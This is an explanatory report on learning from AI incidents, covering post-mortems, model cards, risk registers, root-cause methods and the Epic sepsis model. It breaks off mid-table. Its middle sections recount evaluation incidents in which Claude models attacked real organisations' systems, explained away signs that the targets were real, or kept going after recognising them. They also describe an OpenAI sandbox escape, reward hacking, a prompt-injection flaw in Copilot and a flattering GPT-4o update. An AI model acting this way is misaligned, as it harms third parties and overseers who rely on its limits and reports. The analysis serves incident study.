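# Learning from failures of machine learning systems: how incidents change model cards, risk registers, evaluations and retraining

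## Incidents, post-mortems and the records they should change

A machine learning system is software whose behaviour comes more from training on data than from rules a programmer wrote. When such a system fails in use, its developer can repair only that failure, or can also identify and change the assumption, test or release decision that let it through. Aviation and medicine have taken the broader approach for decades. AI developers are still working out what it requires, partly because a trained model is harder to repair cleanly than a faulty line of code.

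An *incident* is an event in which a deployed or tested AI system caused harm or behaved in a way its developer judges unacceptable. A *near miss* is an event that could have caused harm but did not. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, compared the definitions now in use and found that they differ on whether to include near misses. The OECD and EU AI Act definitions cover only harm that has happened, while the one used by the AI Incident Database, a public archive, also includes "near harm". California's SB 53, a law on the most capable models, also requires developers to report a model that deceives them to get round its monitoring, if the deception materially raises the risk of catastrophe, even when nobody has been hurt yet. A regulator's choice of definition determines who must report what. Developers who want to learn have good reason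 to prefer the broad definition, because a near miss exposes the same weakness as an accident without causing the harm. Yet Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for collecting reports of near misses in AI, although mature high-risk industries collect them routinely.

McGregor (2020) introduced the AI Incident Database in *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents*, arguing that companies kept making the same mistakes because they had no collective memory of past failures. He modeled the database partly on the accident records of commercial aviation. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, for example, learned from what Twitter users wrote to it, and within sixteen hours of its release in 2016 they had taught it to post racist and sexual abuse. Scatter Lab later released a chatbot called Lee Luda, which, according to O'Reilly's *Contemporary Machine Learning Risk Management*,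 repeated many of Tay's most obvious failures. An archive can help prevent such repetition only if somebody looks up the earlier case, understands its cause and changes something because of it.

### The blameless post-mortem

Inside a company, that work usually starts with a *post-mortem*, a written review of what happened in an incident, why, and what will change. *Postmortem Culture*, a chapter in Google's book on site reliability engineering (the work of keeping large online services running), describes how the company does this. Google's engineers write a post-mortem after, for instance, data loss, an outage beyond a set length, or a problem that their monitoring missed and a person had to find. They set these criteria in advance so that nobody has to argue during a crisis about whether the event deserves a review. Senior engineers then check, among other things, whether the draft's account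 of the cause goes deep enough.

The list of *corrective actions* is the part of a post-mortem that matters most for prevention. The term comes from quality management, where its meaning is narrower than in everyday speech. *Cause Analysis and Corrective Action*, from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), distinguishes a corrective action, which removes the cause of a fault so that it does not come back, from a *correction*, which removes only the fault itself, often with no thought about why it arose. To be useful, a corrective action also needs a named owner and a way to check that the owner did it. Under the software company GitLab's *Incident Review*, one person owns each review, links every corrective action to the original incident and is expected to finish the review within ten working days.

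Most large software companies aim for *blameless* post-mortems. The writers assume that everyone involved meant well and acted sensibly on the information they had, then try to find out why that information was wrong or incomplete. Google traces the practice to healthcare and aviation. US aviation has had a confidential reporting system since 1976. In 1997 the psychologist James Reason set out the first full theory of a "just culture", in which people can safely report honest mistakes but still answer for negligence or wilful misconduct.

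John Allspaw, an engineer at the online marketplace Etsy, explained in Kitchen Soap's *Learning from Failure at Etsy* that engineers who expect punishment leave out details. Managers then know less about how people actually do the work, and weaknesses that a frank account would have exposed remain. Firing the engineer, which Allspaw calls "Bad Apple Theory", a phrase from the safety researcher Sidney Dekker, doesn't remove those weaknesses, and another engineer eventually runs into them.

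One worry about blameless post-mortems is that they weaken accountability. The O'Reilly chapter on machine learning risk argues that if nobody's job is at stake when a system fails, possibly nobody in the organisation cares whether it does, and it recommends making an executive answerable for AI incidents. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Incident Review and Postmortem Best Practices* says accountability means taking ownership of the repair, which is compatible with not punishing the person who made the change. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because a company can hold an executive responsible for its safety record and still protect the engineer who explains in detail how a bad version was released. It is harder to say how well blamelessness works, because Google credits its post-mortem culture with fewer outages but gives no figures, and Allspaw argues from experience.

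Practitioners also disagree about the list of actions. Allspaw later told The Pragmatic Engineer that companies confuse fixing things fast with learning, and that engineers write most incident reports "to be filed, not to be read or learned from". The software company Honeycomb stopped tracking action items from its reviews after noticing that they were mostly things its teams would have done anyway. But Honeycomb had around 35 engineers at the time, and a group that size can remember a lesson without writing it down. At an AI developer, one team may train the model while others test it, document it and approve its release, so a lesson known only to the people who attended the meeting will not reach all of these teams.

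### Why learned systems strain the ordinary post-mortem

Almost every step in fixing an ordinary software bug goes wrong with a learned system. When a web form refunds the wrong amount, an engineer can find the faulty line, correct it, and enter the same order again to check that the amount is now right.

Investigators of a machine learning failure can compare versions and vary the inputs to narrow down the cause, but they rarely trace it to a single faulty line of code or other defective part. Sculley, Holt and colleagues observed in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* that developers need machine learning exactly when they cannot express the desired behaviour as program logic. A language model's answer about refunds, for example, depends on billions of numerical weights and on the *harness*, the software around the model that supplies its instructions, memory and tools.

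The behaviour is also statistical, so the same question can get a good answer one day and a bad one the next. Say a chatbot fails on a certain question once in 200 tries. An engineer who makes a repair, asks the question 100 times and sees no failure has learned very little, because the unrepaired chatbot would have passed the same check about 61% of the time (0.995 to the power of 100). To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure if the repair did nothing, the engineer would have to ask about 600 times.

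Some failures happen even though every component works as built. McGregor cites a camera system in China that publicly shamed a woman for jaywalking because her picture was on the side of a passing bus. The system identified her face correctly, but it could not tell a person from an advertisement, and nobody had specified that it should. Ordinary software has similar failures, and *Site Reliability Engineering, 2nd Edition* (Beyer, Jones and colleagues, 2026) devotes a chapter to major outages in which no single component fails. Such failures are closer to the normal case in machine learning, and they are hard to notice because a fluent wrong answer may not set off any alarm. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents.

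The last difficulty, and the one most likely to turn a repair into a new incident, is that changing one part of a model can affect the rest. Sculley and colleagues called this "Changing Anything Changes Everything", because a model mixes its inputs together and adjusting one alters the influence of the others. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) measured something similar in language models in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*. They made ten small factual edits directly to the weights of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, then gave the original and edited versions the same prompts. The two barely differed on standard yes-or-no questions about personality and values, but in free text the edited model drifted into the politics of Belarus, Albania and the Soviet Union (one edit concerned Tirana, the Albanian capital) and was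 more willing to justify harm or deception.

These shifts were real but not large. A second language model was given a description of how the versions differed, along with a fresh answer, and had to judge which version had written the answer. Where the descriptions held up, it scored between 0.63 and 0.71 on average, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Pope and colleagues also examined a version of an older Llama model that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. Its answers to the personality prompts did not detectably change, and it became only slightly vaguer and less accurate elsewhere. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) describes earlier experiments by Betley and colleagues in which the spillover was far more dramatic. Training a model on insecure code made it broadly misaligned on questions unrelated to programming, and training on outdated names for birds led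 it to behave more generally as if it were the nineteenth century. Spillover therefore varies a good deal between repairs. A developer cannot tell in advance how much a repair will cause, and testing only the repaired behaviour will not reveal it.

### A refund that does not exist

In an invented example, an online furniture shop runs a support chatbot built on a language model. A customer writes that her sofa came two weeks late and asks for her delivery fee back. The chatbot apologises and promises her the money within five days, although the shop does not refund delivery fees for late orders.

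Staff settle the matter with the customer and add a line to the chatbot's instructions saying that delivery fees are not refunded for late orders. With this correction, the chatbot will probably give the next customer with a late sofa the right answer. But when a man with a scratched table asks what the shop can do for him, the chatbot offers him 15% off, which is not the shop's policy either.

The shop's engineers then write a post-mortem. They find that the policy document the chatbot reads has no entry on late or damaged goods, and that the model fills gaps in the document with what shops commonly do. From this they define the *failure class*, the set of failures that share a cause with the incident. Here it is any commitment to a customer that no policy supports, which includes the discounts and would include an invented warranty. The AI Incident Database has a related concept, the "variant",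 which *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) defines as an event with causes, harms and system characteristics similar to those of an earlier incident. The engineers have to judge how broad to make the class. "Wrong answers about late sofas" would have left out the table, and "wrong answers" is too broad to test for.

Once the engineers have identified the class of failure, they can go through the shop's records. In a *model card*, a developer states what a model is for, how it was tested, how well it did and where it fails. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed these one- or two-page documents after a series of cases in which systematic errors came to light only when affected users spoke up. The shop had written "97% accurate on policy questions" in its card, but every question used to calculate that figure had an answer in the policy document.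 The engineers add this restriction to the card and list unsupported commitments as a known failure.

The *risk register* is the shop's maintained list of what could go wrong, with a likelihood, a severity, safeguards and an owner for each risk. The *Risk Register* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, includes what an organisation understands about its risks "over time", so a register that nobody revises after an incident doesn't meet the definition. The shop had rated "chatbot misquotes policy" as unlikely and named the policy document as the safeguard, but that safeguard doesn't work where the policy has no entry. The owner therefore adds unsupported commitments as a separate risk, with a likelihood that reflects two known cases.

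The engineers next update the *evaluation suite*, the repeatable tests that the shop runs on each version of the chatbot. Asking about the late sofa again would only check the correction. To test for the class of failure, they need questions on many subjects the policy does not cover, worded in different ways and each asked many times. They also need questions about refunds the shop does give, because otherwise a chatbot that refused every refund would pass all the tests.

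*Training data* are the examples a model learns from, and *reward signals* are the scores that make some kinds of answer more likely during training. If the people who rated the chatbot's answers preferred a generous promise to "I'll pass this to a colleague", training encouraged the failure. The shop can tell raters to check each promise against the policy, and can add training examples in which the chatbot refers questions the policy doesn't cover to staff. Well-meant changes to training can also do damage. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports that models trained on warmer answers became less reliable, even though the instructions for rewriting those answers said to preserve every factual detail. A shop that rents its model from an AI company may have no access to training, in which case it will have to change the instructions, the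 policy document and the harness instead.

*Release rules* set the conditions for releasing a new version to customers and for withdrawing it. The shop makes the new tests *launch-blocking*, so a version that makes too many unsupported promises cannot be released, and it names the person who can order a *rollback* to the earlier version. It applies the same rules to edits of the chatbot's instructions, because the line about delivery fees had gone live untested.

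## Finding out why a learned system failed

The furniture shop rewrote its model card, tests and release rules because its engineers had concluded that the chatbot fills gaps in the policy document with what shops commonly do. If they were wrong, most of that work would not address the problem. An outdated copy of the policy document, or a harness that passed the model only half the document, could have produced the same promise of a refund. An investigation has to distinguish these explanations, preferably before the evidence is lost.

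### Preserving the evidence and repeating the failure

Investigators begin by saving the full conversation, the instructions and documents the model received, the exact versions of the model and harness, and settings such as the temperature, which controls how random the answers are. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) point out in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that such records can disappear quickly. When they wrote, Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and both Anthropic and OpenAI offered some customers agreements under which they stored nothing. For *agents*, AI systems that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser, they recommend keeping complete logs for a set period, extending it when an incident needs investigation, and starting with a longer period for agents that spend users' money or do other risky work. Developers should also log what changed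 in each new version, since a recent change may well have caused the failure.

Logs can be false as well as missing. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, the AI evaluation nonprofit METR found that 7% of the transcripts it examined at OpenAI in August 2026 were fake. In October, METR argued that developers should treat the tools that record AI behaviour as security-critical infrastructure.

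Investigators next try to reproduce the failure. One attempt proves little either way, so they need many. They can rebuild the situation and run it from the beginning, or they can cut the saved transcript just before the bad action and have the model continue from there a hundred times. The second method, called *resampling*, takes little effort and lets investigators change a single line to see what difference it makes. However, the transcript still contains the model's earlier misbehaviour, which may make further misbehaviour more likely. Rebuilding the situation avoids this problem, but the new version seldom matches the original closely. If the failure never returns when engineers run the model alone, they have reason to suspect the harness or the machines.

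### Separating the layers

A wrong answer can come from the training data, the model's weights, the harness, the *serving infrastructure* (the computers and software that run the model for its users), the way people use the system, or the organisation that approved it. Investigators can rarely identify the source from the answer alone.

Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, examined Microsoft's incident records from June 2020 to February 2024. They traced 27.2% of the severe incidents to infrastructure, 24.5% to configuration, 21.5% to bugs in code, 14.1% to customers using the service wrongly and 12.7% to operators' mistakes. None of these categories covers a model's training, partly because most incidents in the sample were slow services or failed deployments, and only 14.5% involved bad output or a malfunctioning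 content filter. But even gibberish, which looks like a fault in the model, sometimes came from faulty graphics processors. In 2025, Anthropic similarly traced complaints about worse answers to bugs in its serving infrastructure.

The 38.3% share of incidents reported by people rather than monitors also comes from this study, compared with 13.7% in Microsoft's other cloud services. Many of the monitors for generative AI were adapted from tools for other kinds of software, and they raised more false alarms (11.0% of their alerts, against 3.8% elsewhere). Late or vague detection makes the investigation harder, because a monitor's alert usually includes the name of the failing service and some diagnostic data, while a customer's complaint doesn't. Engineers had to reassign 14.3% of the incidents reported by people to a different team.

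Chen and colleagues found that generative AI incidents took about 70% longer to bring under control than others. Under that pressure, engineers choose the fastest fix, often a rollback. Only 7.6% of the fixes were code changes, although code bugs caused 21.5% of the incidents, so a closed ticket is poor evidence that anyone removed the cause. These findings come from one company, and nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview, so the gap in detection may have narrowed since.

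Agents can also fail in other ways because they act through tools and read material written by strangers. Ezell and colleagues sort the possible causes of agent failures into three groups and identify the records an investigator needs for each.

| Group | What it covers | Records that help to test it |
|---|---|---|
| System factors | Training data and feedback, training methods, the developer's standing instructions, the harness | System documentation, change logs, harness logs |
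| Contextual factors | How the user defined the task, which tools the agent had, what information it could reach | User prompts, web pages and other outside material, tool versions, permissions and errors |
| Cognitive errors | Failing to notice something, to understand it, to choose well or to carry out the choice | The model's written reasoning, its answers and actions |

Cognitive errors immediately precede the harm, but they arise from the other two groups. "Cognitive" here describes observable behaviour and doesn't imply a human-like mind. A coding agent adding payments to a website could make four kinds of cognitive error, each of which suggests a different repair. It might overlook existing code (observation), miss that a subscription requires monthly billing (understanding), build its own card form when a safer one is available (decision-making), or leave out error handling (execution).

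Ezell and colleagues apply the scheme to EchoLeak, a 2025 flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot through which an outsider's email could make the assistant reveal private data. Public accounts don't show whether the model failed to distinguish the outsider's instructions from the user's, or distinguished them and followed the outsider's anyway. The two failures need different training, and only the logs and the model's written reasoning could show which one occurred, though a model's written reasoning does not always match the process that produced its action.

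People outside a company seldom know the real technical causes of a failure, so Pittaras and McGregor (2022), in *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, built a method for inferring likely causes from public reports. For the chatbot Lee Luda, the method gives "distributional bias", which does not show whether, for instance, the developer had given its human raters bad instructions. The framework of Ezell and colleagues is more precise, but it only generates hypotheses. They give one worked example and report no test of whether investigators who use the framework reach better conclusions.

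### Testing a suspected cause, and when to stop

To test a hypothesis, investigators remove the suspected cause, leave everything else unchanged and run the case again. The furniture shop's engineers could add an entry on damaged goods to the policy document and ask the chatbot about the scratched table a few hundred times. If it stops inventing discounts, the gap in the document probably mattered. They should then delete an entry on a subject the chatbot handles well, such as exchanges. If it starts inventing terms for exchanges, the evidence for the hypothesis is much stronger.

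Removing one suspected cause at a time can mislead when causes overlap. If either of two faults is enough to produce the failure, removing one doesn't stop it, and the investigator wrongly rules that fault out. Some changes also do harm only in combination. After an April 2025 update made GPT-4o excessively flattering, OpenAI wrote that several changes had each looked beneficial alone but may have contributed to the problem when combined. When removing single causes doesn't explain the failure, the investigator has to test pairs, or return to the last good version and restore the changes one by one.

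Each cause also has a cause of its own. The chatbot made the promise because the document had a gap, and the gap was there because nobody had compared the document with the questions customers ask. Nobody had done that because the document had no owner, and it had no owner because the shop was rushing to launch before Christmas. The shop can't change the date of Christmas, so the useful answers are the causes just before it that the shop can change, such as the document's lack of an owner.

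A sensible rule is to continue until the investigators find a cause that a named person can change, that explains the other known failures of the same class, and that makes the failure disappear in a test when changed. They can stop once a further answer wouldn't alter the list of corrective actions. Stopping at "human error" or "the model hallucinated" is almost always too early, since both only rename the event. Investigators can also stop without finding a root cause if a change demonstrably reduces the failure, provided the post-mortem records the cause as unknown.

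### Fault trees and control-based analysis

Asking "why" repeatedly suits an accident with a single chain of causes. Engineers at Bell Laboratories developed the *fault tree* in the early 1960s, for a missile launch system, to handle several chains at once. The analyst puts the accident at the top and works downwards, joining causes with AND where all of them must occur and with OR where any one is enough. If the causes are independent, the probability under an AND is the product of their probabilities, and the probability under an OR with two causes of probability p₁ and p₂ is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂).

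Suppose 5% of the questions put to the furniture shop's chatbot concern something the policy does not cover, the chatbot makes an unsupported promise in 10% of those cases, and an automatic check misses half of these promises. Customers then receive an unsupported promise in answer to 0.05 × 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.25% of questions, or one in 400. The tree shows that fixing any one of the three faults would prevent the failure. But the arithmetic holds only if the check fails independently of the chatbot. If the check compares answers with the same incomplete document, it may miss all of these promises, which would double the rate to one in 200.

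Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has argued that this style of analysis works well when a part breaks but badly when an accident happens even though every part worked as intended. Her alternative treats an accident as a failure of control. The analyst maps everyone and everything responsible for keeping the system safe, from software to managers and regulators, along with the actions each can take and the feedback each receives. The analyst then asks what each one was supposed to prevent, what it did, and what assumptions about the situation made that action seem right.

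At the shop, control-based analysis leads to the support manager. She believed the policy document was complete because the model card listed 97% accuracy and she received no reports of questions the document failed to answer. An analyst drawing a fault tree could easily leave her out, since no part of her work had broken down. But control-based analysis gives no probabilities. It can find twenty weaknesses in supervision without showing which to fix first, whereas a fault tree shows when one barrier lies on every path to the accident. The two methods work best together, with control-based analysis supplying branches of the tree that nobody had thought to draw.

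### Anthropic's first diagnosis of its 2026 incidents

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a sealed test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data. Anthropic then searched the records of its own cybersecurity evaluations, in which a model must break into a fictional company's machines to find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, described six runs out of 141,006 in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the partner that built the tests.

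Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", where *alignment* means the degree to which a model reliably acts as its developers intend. On this account, the models attacked real systems because they mistook them for part of the exercise, and they had some reason to. Most of the remedies followed from this diagnosis: closer checks on test environments and vendors, clearer limits in the prompts, and more monitoring of transcripts.

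There was precedent for starting with an innocent explanation. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on how to investigate bad actions by AI models, notes that closer study of alarming behaviour has mostly found benign causes. But the July post already contained evidence against an innocent explanation. Claude Mythos 5 had reasoned that its plan to publish a malicious software package would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, then argued its way back to the view that everything was simulated. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was real and carried on. Anthropic was somewhat reassured that the newest of the three, an unreleased research model, stopped by itself when it realised it was attacking a real company.

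### The evidence that changed the diagnosis

On August 4 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported an incident from its own testing. It had run one challenge 122 times with several models, and in 10 runs an agent acted against real people or organisations. AISI had given the models internet access on purpose, so this time the cause was not a misconfiguration. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of the 10 runs to Mythos 5, which made 43 attempts. The other models together account for one in 79 attempts. Such a large difference on the same challenge is hard to explain unless the model itself played a part. The difference doesn't show what the model took to be real, and Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) quoted AISI's researchers as still unsure about that.

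By August 31, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) still included the operational failure in the diagnosis, but added motivated reasoning, meaning that the models may have interpreted evidence so that they could continue, and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. It was still unclear whether the models had knowingly ignored the signs.

On September 9 Anthropic withdrew its July account of what the models had believed, conceding that it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about themselves. Its researchers had since gone beyond reading the transcripts and shown fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident separately. The copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems, a conclusion the model had clearly drawn about 1% of the time during the incident. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because the copies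 were answering a direct question and had not spent hours on a task described as a simulation. Still, the model could evidently recognise signs of real systems that it had explained away during the incident.

If a false belief had caused the attack, evidence against the belief should have prevented it. In the more telling experiments, the researchers resampled from the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, adding signs that the internet was real. The model then wrote that the internet might be real in about 88% of re-runs, up from about 11%, but it still acted outside the test in about 45% of re-runs, roughly the same as without the signs. A line stating outright that the system was live on the public internet stopped the plan every time, although in 22% of re-runs the model looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. The false belief therefore contributed to the attack,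 but doubt about it was not enough to stop the model.

Opus 4.7, by contrast, continued to engage its target in 67% of re-runs when given proof that the target was a long-established business, compared with 69% before. A notice that access was not permitted cut the figure to 23%, and in nearly all of those re-runs the model only read data. An explicit prohibition from the operator cut it to zero. The model had already identified the company as real and had assumed it had permission, so better evidence that the company was real would have been the wrong fix.

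The research model's decision to back off, which had supported the optimism in July, turned out to be mostly luck. When Anthropic re-ran the episode from that point, the model backed off within ten turns in only 5.5% of re-runs. But when it had a command for ending an impossible task without penalty, it gave up in every re-run within four turns of losing its original target. A fourth incident, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, points to the same weakness in the harness. That model had accidentally made its task impossible and tried eight times to abandon it, but a misconfiguration kept the run going.

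Anthropic missed this incident in July because it overlooked a set of transcripts in its search. It found them while collecting material for an outside review, then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. It also recreated the situation in a simulation to see how newer models would behave. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The differences between models are better evidence than any single rate. The rates themselves are probably too high, since an automated tester was actively trying to provoke the models, and a model that said this environment was fake was correct.

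### How the remedies reached training

As the diagnosis widened, Anthropic added more repairs. By the end of August it had a monitor that could block an action and end the run in real time, and new rules for outside testers. Testers must verify that the environment is sealed before each evaluation and confirm that the task has a solution. They must also phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as descriptions of the test, which may be false.

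Anthropic also suspected its *reinforcement learning* environments, the practice tasks in which a model learns by trial and reward. Some had defects that let a model earn the reward by cheating. During a freeze in April, months before the incidents came to light, Anthropic had flagged more than 10% of its environments for various problems, and it later found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. To test the suspicion, researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 exploitable environments. In simulations, this model attacked outside systems and tampered with its own reward, misbehaving more severely than any production model. The experiment shows that such training can produce this kind of behaviour, but not that it caused these incidents.

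Anthropic searched directly for the cause in Mythos 5's training, but the results were inconclusive. Mild forms of biased reasoning appeared in 3.4% of episodes early in training and 2.0% late, so the training did not obviously reward it. Anthropic does now say it was a mistake to leave out early versions of tasks that reward a model for accepting a legitimate obstacle. It had trained one version of Mythos 5 with these tasks and one without, and it released the one without, which employees found more usable and which had scored only slightly worse on alignment tests.

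To check, researchers resumed training from a midpoint and added more such tasks. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased, the resulting model averaged about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5. This experiment applied the removal test to training, and its result supports adding the tasks even though the root cause remains unknown. The size of the original mistake is uncertain because the experiment used 12 scenarios and an AI grader, and the new set of tasks was broader than the one Anthropic had left out.

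The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* instead places the problem in the supply chain for evaluations, since one partner had built all four tests. Anthropic agrees that a properly sealed environment would have prevented the incidents, so the open connection would appear under every branch of a fault tree. But the supply chain can't explain AISI's result, where the connection was intentional and one model accounted for nearly all the harmful actions. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs the model to attack anything. However, many agents in ordinary use have internet access by design, and repairing only the test environments would have no effect on them.

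### The outside investigation

Anthropic signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation, initially lasting eight weeks. The agreement gives investigators access to further transcripts and to employees who are free to share confidential information. According to The Decoder, METR had already said that such an investigation should establish whether investigators can trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and whether the developer's planned countermeasures would reliably address the cause.

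As of November 23, 2026, METR's list of publications included no report on the Anthropic incidents. The list also omits METR's August investigation at OpenAI, so this is weak evidence that no report exists. Even a published report may leave questions open. For a separate study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR share its main conclusions but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. For now, the revised diagnosis is Anthropic's analysis of its own models, although Anthropic has released the Mythos 5 transcript for anyone to examine.

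## Rechecking the performance claims behind the release

A diagnosis explains why a system failed, but not what else its developer wrongly believed about it. A release depends on many beliefs, which are often unstated assumptions behind a single number, like the furniture shop's "97% accurate on policy questions". After an incident, the developer has to check which beliefs still hold and recompute the numbers that depended on the others.

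### Writing the claims down

A team can recheck a claim only if someone recorded it. Leveson's *Managing Operational Risk through an Assumption-Based Leading Safety Indicators Program* starts from the assumptions on which safety depends, including assumptions about management and engineering. UL 4600, a safety standard for driverless vehicles and similar products, ties safety claims to measurements. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) explains that each indicator compares a measured value with a threshold and belongs to one claim in the *safety case*, the structured argument that the product is safe enough. The claim counts as violated if the value crosses the threshold, but it can still be false if the value does not.

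Most releases depend on at least five claims. The table lists each one as the furniture shop might have recorded it, along with its status after the chatbot promised a refund the shop doesn't offer.

| Claim | As the shop might record it | After the refund incident |
|---|---|---|
| The test data resemble real use | Our test questions cover what customers ask about | Refuted: every test question had an answer in the policy document |
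| The metric tracks the harm | Higher accuracy means fewer costly mistakes | In doubt: the score treats an invented refund like a wrong opening time |
| The threshold suits the setting | The automatic check is strict enough to stop bad promises and lenient enough to pass good answers | In doubt: one missed promise doesn't give a miss rate |
| Performance holds in every group | Customers with late or damaged orders get answers as good as everyone else's | In doubt: both known failures concern such orders |
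| A human will catch errors | Staff see any promise of money before the customer does | Refuted: the customer saw it first |

The claim about the metric is easy to overlook because a score can look good while the harm grows, as happened with the OpenAI update that made GPT-4o's responses flattering.

### What one incident can refute

One invented refund is usually weak evidence against a claim about a chatbot's error rate if the chatbot has answered thousands of customers. If the shop had claimed that at most one answer in 1,000 contains an unsupported promise, it should expect up to ten such answers in 10,000, so a single complaint is consistent with the claim. The same complaint after only 20 answers would be much stronger evidence against it, because a chatbot at the claimed limit would have about a 2% chance of making such a promise that early (1 − 0.999²⁰). Reviewers therefore need to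 know how many answers the chatbot has given and how many bad ones customers may not have reported.

One counterexample, however, is enough to refute a claim that something cannot happen. Six runs out of 141,006 refuted Anthropic's claim that its cybersecurity evaluations had no internet access. Similarly, the late sofa refutes the claim that staff see every promise first, but the 97% figure is still correct for the questions in the test.

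Developers easily mistake a claim about a rate for a guarantee. The shop, for instance, had treated an average of 97% as if it meant the policy document would prevent every unsupported promise. To check a claim about a rate, the shop needs a fresh sample large enough to show a difference that matters.

### Recomputing an error rate when the users change

An overall error rate is an average over groups of cases, weighted by the size of each group. If group 1 makes up a share w₁ of the cases and the system gets a fraction e₁ of them wrong, and so on for the other groups, the overall error rate is

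E = w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + … + wₙeₙ, where the shares add up to 1.

The shop's test gave zero weight to questions the policy does not cover. In the earlier fault tree, these made up 5% of real questions, and the chatbot made an unsupported promise in 10% of them. If it gets 3% of the other questions wrong, as in the test, the corrected error rate is 0.95 × 3% + 0.05 × 10% = 3.35%. Accuracy falls from 97% to 96.65%, which hardly anyone would notice.

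Then the shop's courier goes on strike, and the share of questions the policy doesn't cover rises to 30%. The error rate rises to 0.70 × 3% + 0.30 × 10% = 5.1%. Unsupported promises, counted before the automatic check, rise from 0.5% to 3% of answers, although the chatbot hasn't changed.

The same arithmetic helps to explain a rise in errors. Writing the new values with a prime, the change in the overall rate is

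E′ − E = Σ (w′ − w)e + Σ w′(e′ − e), summed over the groups.

The first sum is the part due to a change in who uses the system or what they ask, and the second is the part due to worse performance within groups. During the strike the second sum is zero, so looking for a fault in the latest version of the model would waste time. The calculation works only if the reviewers have separated the right groups, and an incident is often the first evidence that a group exists.

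### The Epic sepsis model at Michigan

Hospitals have tested the release claims for Epic Systems' sepsis model unusually thoroughly. *Sepsis* is an extreme response to infection that damages the organs, and about one in three patients who die in a US hospital has it. Epic, which supplies patient record software to more than half of US hospitals, sells a model that repeatedly scores each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100. Staff receive an alert when the score reaches a threshold the hospital chooses. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, Epic built the first version on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015.

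Epic had reported an *AUC* of 0.76 to 0.83 for the model, in its own documents and in data reported with other health systems. AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't, so assigning scores at random would give an AUC of about 0.5.

In June 2021, Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published what they described as the first independent validation of the model. They reviewed the records of 27,697 adults across 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays, or 6.6%. The model's AUC was 0.63. At Michigan's threshold of 6, it missed 67% of sepsis cases while raising alerts in 18% of all stays.

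Epic replied, in Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*, that the analysis left out the tuning a hospital should do before using the model, and that a higher threshold would have given fewer false alarms. The point about false alarms is fair, but a higher threshold cannot catch more cases, and the model was already missing two thirds of them. The threshold also cannot explain the low AUC, because AUC does not depend on the threshold a hospital chooses.

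### Working out how many alerts are correct

A nurse who receives an alert wants to know how likely it is to be right. That depends on three quantities. *Sensitivity* (s) is the share of sepsis cases that set off an alert, *specificity* (c) is the share of other cases that don't, and *prevalence* (p) is the share of all cases that are sepsis. Out of N hospital stays, N × p × s produce a correct alert and N × (1 − p) × (1 − c) produce a false one. Dividing the correct alerts by all alerts gives the *positive predictive value* (PPV):

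PPV = ps / (ps + (1 − p)(1 − c)).

At Michigan, the model flagged 843 of the 2,552 stays with sepsis, a sensitivity of 33%. It also flagged 6,128 of the 35,903 stays without sepsis, so its specificity was 83%. Only 843 of the 6,971 stays it flagged, or 12%, involved sepsis. Calculating this share from the 6.6% prevalence, the sensitivity and the specificity gives the same result: 0.066 × 0.33 / (0.066 × 0.33 + 0.934 × 0.17) = 0.12.

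In the study, when the model raised no alert, the patient had no sepsis 95% of the time, only slightly more than the 93.4% of all patients who had no sepsis. The model found a patient with sepsis whom clinicians had not treated with antibiotics in time 183 times, or once for every 38 stays it flagged.

An earlier study, *Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health System* (Bennett, Russell and colleagues, 2019), had reported much better performance. It examined 8,206 stays at five Colorado hospitals in 2017, and one author worked at Epic.

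| | Colorado, 2017 | Michigan, 2018–2019 |
|---|---|---|
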